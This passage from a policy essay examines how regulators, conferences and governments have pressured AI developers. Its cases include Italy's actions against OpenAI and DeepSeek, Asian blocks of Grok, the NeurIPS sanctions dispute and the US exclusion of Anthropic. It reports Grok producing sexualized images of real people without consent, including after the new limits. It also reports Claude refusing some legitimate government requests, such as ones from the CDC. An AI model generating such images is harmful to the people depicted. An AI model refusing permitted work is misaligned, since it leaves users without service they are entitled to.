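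If the Garante was right about the campaign, OpenAI met the demands it had to satisfy before returning to Italy but neglected one that was due afterward. The Garante could have restored the ban but fined OpenAI instead, and OpenAI contested the fine for more than a year. Members of an exclusion pact would face the same problem if they readmitted a developer in return for promises, so they should require the most important changes before readmission.

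### DeepSeek's answer to the same regulator

In January 2025 the Garante questioned DeepSeek about its chatbot, which millions of people had downloaded within days. The two Chinese companies behind it replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and in its announcement it called their reply "entirely insufficient". Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) made the limitation on processing definitive, whereas the one on ChatGPT had been provisional.

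D'Ottavio reports in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that the DeepSeek app had disappeared from Italian app stores by the day of the order, but people could still reach the website. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so other companies could offer the same model to Italians whatever DeepSeek did.

OpenAI had better reasons to give in than DeepSeek did. It had been selling subscriptions since February 2023, and it set up its Irish subsidiary on March 24, six days before the ban. With a European office about to open, it could hardly claim to be outside European law, and a dispute with Italy could have spread to other European regulators. DeepSeek's app was free, and the company had no comparable business in Europe.

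But DeepSeek has cooperated with some other regulators. After South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. So its first answer to the Garante is weak evidence that Chinese developers in general will ignore foreign demands.

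### Grok's images of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into Elon Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. On January 8 xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to BOL News' *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content* (2026). This reduced the number of people who could make the images but allowed anyone who paid to continue.

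Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so the next day, making them the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*, 2026). Indonesia's communications ministry said it was protecting women and children from fake pornography, and it asked X for an immediate explanation (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images*, 2026). The Philippines blocked Grok a few days later.

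On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month. Indonesia followed on February 1, about three weeks after its block began, and warned that it would block Grok again if the problem returned.

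Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the changes were announced found that its public account produced far fewer such images. But in private conversations the chatbot still made them in most attempts, even when the reporters said that the people shown had not consented. The governments that had restored access didn't block Grok again over these results.

The Asian blocks also don't fully explain the changes xAI did make. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and California's attorney general began one on January 14, the day X announced the new limits. The European Commission followed on January 26. The British and European regulators can impose fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, which probably worried xAI more than losing its Indonesian users for a few weeks.

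Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies kept the apps, although they had removed Parler in 2021. X had far more users than Parler and an owner much better able to fight back. xAI was already suing Apple, alleging that it favored ChatGPT over competing chatbots, and a removal would have given xAI a new complaint to raise in court.

### NeurIPS and the Chinese counter-boycott

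NeurIPS, one of the most important AI research conferences, backed down after moving to exclude institutions under US sanctions. On March 23, 2026, it added a rule to its handbook against accepting papers from these institutions, which it said American law required, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). The rule had nothing to do with safety, and a sanctioned institution could become eligible only by getting off the US government's list.

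Accounts of the original rule differ. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reports that it covered the Treasury's main sanctions list, which includes about 873 Chinese entities. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the rule linked to a Treasury page with a broader set of restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow.

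Chinese scientific organizations responded with their own boycott. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation, a professional association, urged researchers to have nothing to do with the conference unless it changed the rule, and that some senior researchers resigned. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when it evaluated scientists. Unlike a call for solidarity, CAST's measures gave individual researchers a selfish reason to stay away.

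Within days NeurIPS apologized, replaced the link and clarified the text. It blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. But institutions on the narrower list still couldn't submit papers. The organizers said this matched their policy in earlier years, so the counter-boycott seems to have roughly restored that policy.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that, despite the apology, CAST was still refusing to recognize papers accepted for the 2026 conference as of April 19, and Chinese researchers were debating whether to submit any before the May deadline. It describes the dispute as underscoring China's need for a research system that doesn't depend on the United States. If CAST already wanted such a system, the mistake by NeurIPS gave it a reason to continue the boycott whether or not the conference corrected the rule.

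### Why some targets gave way

| Target | What the other side demanded | What the target could lose | How it could retaliate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | A promise about one research center | Contact with leading AI researchers | Barely at all | It made the promise within hours, and the boycott ended in five days |
| OpenAI, in Italy | Seven listed changes | Italian users, and perhaps good relations with other European regulators | By staying out of Italy | It met the conditions and returned in four weeks |
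| DeepSeek, in Italy | Answers about its use of personal data | Italian users of a free app | It had little need to | It denied that European law applied |
| xAI, in Indonesia and Malaysia | An end to sexualized images of real people | Users in both countries, and perhaps in others | Through lawsuits and political contacts, mostly in the United States | It added limits that worked only partly, and access returned within about three weeks |
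| Sanctioned institutions, at NeurIPS | Nothing they could readily do | A place to publish | Other Chinese researchers could stay away | NeurIPS corrected the rule within days |

Specific demands seem to have helped. OpenAI knew exactly which changes would get ChatGPT back into Italy, while Indonesia began by asking X for an explanation and settled for a fix that left much of the problem in place. But Italy's demands were also easy to meet, so we can't tell from these cases whether OpenAI complied for that reason or because the demands were specific.

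Comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek is more useful, because the same regulator applied the same privacy law to both. OpenAI, which had more to lose in Europe, cooperated. This fits Miller's finding that American nuclear sanctions mainly deterred countries that depended on the United States. But the comparison covers only two companies, and the Garante handled them differently. It gave OpenAI a list of conditions within two weeks of the ban, but issued a definitive order against DeepSeek on the day the company replied.

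Retaliation mattered most at NeurIPS. Chinese researchers write a large share of the papers at the main AI conferences, so NeurIPS and these researchers needed each other about equally. KAIST had no such leverage over its critics, who could easily do without visits to South Korea. If many members of a pact used a frontier developer's models every day, the developer's position would be closer to that of the Chinese researchers than to KAIST's, because it could retaliate by raising the members' prices or cutting off their access.

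### Product changes and frontier development

No one behind these boycotts and bans demanded that a developer change how it builds its most capable models. Italy came closest, because it told OpenAI to let people object to the use of their data for training. But OpenAI could comply without delaying a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities or limiting the compute it used. Indonesia and Malaysia objected to certain images, which xAI could try to block by adding filters to a finished product.

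Some demands could cost a developer far more to meet than others. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a month in profit in a country that then blocks it. If the country wants a privacy notice, some web forms and an age check, which together cost $2 million, the developer recovers the money in a little over a day of restored access. If the country instead demands that the developer delay its next model by six months worldwide, at a cost of $3 billion, the developer would lose less by accepting any ban shorter than five years. If ten such countries made the demand together, the break-even point would fall to six months, and the developer might well agree.

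The European Union has asked for larger changes like these in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but developers do not have to sign the code to sell in the EU. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers who sign this chapter promise to assess these risks before release and to decide in advance which risks they would not accept.

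Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", the EU's main AI law, according to Kroet (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially on copyright. Google signed the whole code despite worrying that it could slow innovation and expose trade secrets, as The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins* reported.

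Neither Meta nor xAI lost access to the European market for declining. The code is voluntary, and signing it is only one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which binds non-signers too. The Commission said that non-signers might receive more requests for information. The signers didn't agree to avoid Meta, and European customers could still use its models. A company of Meta's size probably preferred extra paperwork to commitments it disliked.

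xAI's partial signature also shows how little a safety commitment may have to do with the conduct that gets a developer excluded. It had accepted the safety chapter about six months before governments blocked Grok, but the chapter is mainly about catastrophic risks, so even perfect compliance with it might not have prevented the images.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model, whether or not the developer signed the code. The Commission could use these powers to make access to the whole European market depend on how a developer manages the risks of its most capable models, which would give the developer far more reason to change than Italy or Indonesia could alone.

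## The US government's exclusion of Anthropic

The European Commission could use market access to make developers more careful, but in 2026 the US government used its power as a customer to press Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of its models. When the company refused, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models and told military contractors to cut their ties with Anthropic. The government acted alone, so this wasn't an exclusion pact, but it is a rare test of what happens when a frontier developer loses access to a powerful customer.

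### A deadline over two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself.

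That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human supervision, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

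At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on March 3.

Taken literally, Hegseth's order covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with compute and also sell to the military. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost most of the computers it needed to serve any customer. The California court called the order a "secondary boycott", and the government conceded that no law authorized it. The formal designation was much narrower. After the first court rulings, JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained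 that contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work on covered systems but could otherwise do business with Anthropic.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government argued that the military can't depend on a supplier that might refuse a task during a war. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits.

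The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Anthropic replied that its two limits existed only in the contract. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and its contractors also tested each new model before using it. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the overseas operation.

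Anthropic's lawyer also said the government could simply decline to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government's worry is reasonable for a customer. Lawfare, which thought the designation had serious legal problems, agreed that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues". But this worry is mainly a reason to buy from another vendor, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. It also helps justify a ban on Claude in contractors' military work, since the Pentagon would depend on that work too, but it gives no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write advertisements.

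### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military systems | A 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Whose sabotage or interference it covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
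| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come before the designation | Could come afterward |

The California case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, and the court ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's order.

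The difference in wording helps explain the split, since "any person" plainly includes an American company, but it is hard to call such a company an adversary for bargaining stubbornly. The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on a complaint in a Pentagon memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on March 4, the day after the formal designation. The majority in Washington thought the government had enough evidence that relying on Claude was risky.

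On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

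### Who kept dealing with Anthropic

Federal agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The agency that manages government purchasing suspended Claude the same day, and the State Department and the Treasury followed within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These companies had not promised to shun Anthropic, but they feared losing government business, much as German merchants feared losing their trading rights.

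The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft were harder to deter, and said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defense work. They had a lot to lose by dropping Anthropic, since they had invested in it and it was also their customer.

The government's resolve soon weakened. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering to selected organizations for cyberdefense. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month, and the White House budget office was working on rules to let other agencies use it. The March ruling had already suspended Trump's order, so NASA was free to use Mythos. But the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose other designation was still in force. Unless the Pentagon had granted it an exception, the agency was defecting from its own department's exclusion.

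The Pentagon still reaffirmed the designation in June (Amy Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). It seems to have wanted to maintain the penalty but keep access to some of what Anthropic could offer.

### What the other developers agreed to supply

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and he was right. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Google followed in April with an agreement that reportedly allowed use for any lawful government purpose.

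OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard but relied on technical safeguards and on keeping its models in the cloud, where its staff could monitor them. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance of Americans a few days later, and Sam Altman admitted the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google's contract reportedly included language that its AI shouldn't be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

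The wording matters because surveillance can be legal. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of 50 million Americans from a data broker and wants to use AI to search them for people who attended a protest. If no law forbade the search, a contract that allows all lawful uses would permit it. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would probably still prohibit it.

Before the deadline, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic and reject the same demands. A joint refusal would have been close to an exclusion pact against the Pentagon. If the three companies had held to it, the Pentagon would have had to rely on xAI or weaker models, or give way. But each company could win a contract by accepting the terms Anthropic had refused, and nobody could penalize one that did. In the California case, 38 employees of major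 AI companies filed a brief warning of a chilling effect on debate about AI's dangers.

### More customers, for several reasons

The day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Deletions of the ChatGPT app in the United States roughly quadrupled that day, according to the research company Sensor Tower. The timing makes it very likely that the dispute won Anthropic users. But some of them may have been reacting to OpenAI's deal rather than to Anthropic's exclusion, so Anthropic might have gained fewer if no rival had replaced it so quickly.

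Claude was also climbing the rankings before the dispute reached a crisis. It was outside the top 100 in late January and in the top 20 for most of February, after Anthropic released a new model and ran Super Bowl ads mocking advertising in chatbots.

Revenue growth is even harder to attribute to the dispute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in mid-February, before the ban, and to more than $30 billion by early April. If it had kept growing at the pace of those first six weeks, it would have reached about $24 billion by April. The dispute could account for part of the remaining $6 billion, but so could better models and the spread of AI coding tools. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are less likely than individuals to choose a model out of sympathy.

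The exclusion was also in full effect only briefly, because the California court suspended its broadest parts after four weeks. When the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, Lin replied that this reflected the suspension. Anthropic had estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A million new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, which is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth but far less than the estimated loss.

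App downloads reflect the choices of some motivated customers, so they don't measure public opinion. In the Washington case, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and only one supported the government. Anthropic's support came from groups that included retired military officers, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. But people who agree with the Pentagon have less reason to file a brief, because the Justice Department is already making their argument.

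### Why Anthropic didn't give in

Anthropic kept both limits. The government's demand was specific and had a clear deadline, as Italy's demands on OpenAI did, but Anthropic had much more reason to resist than OpenAI. It told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The agreement at stake was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. The company might have lost more than that by dropping the limits, if employees and customers who had chosen it for its caution had left.

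Accepting the terms might not have prevented the exclusion, either. The government later told the California court it was worried that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had accepted the terms by the deadline. If she was right, the company had no reliable way to avoid exclusion.

The exclusion also did not make Anthropic more extreme. The company added no new restrictions on military work and kept offering the government its newest model for cyberdefense.

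A reckless developer might well respond differently. Anthropic was defending restrictions that it considered part of its identity, and doing so helped its reputation with many customers. A developer that had skipped safety tests to save time would have less to be proud of, and might agree to run them if a large customer insisted. We can infer little from Anthropic's experience about whether such a developer would agree, or whether other customers would take its side if it refused, especially since demand for Anthropic's models was already growing so fast.

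### The same power, used against caution

The case shows that a government can exclude a developer for being cautious as well as for being reckless. The laws that the Pentagon invoked were meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, and Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of them before the Anthropic case. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand.

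The government has other powers of this kind. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1.

An exclusion pact that governments run, or that relies on them to label developers, would carry the same risk. If cloud companies agreed to drop any developer that a federal agency called unsafe, a later administration could apply the label to a developer that refused to build weapons, and the companies would have to cut it off. The pact would be harder to misuse if its members excluded a developer only for failing a named test, and if the testers had no other business with that developer. The Pentagon did not keep these roles separate. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote Anthropic's while still negotiating the company's contract.
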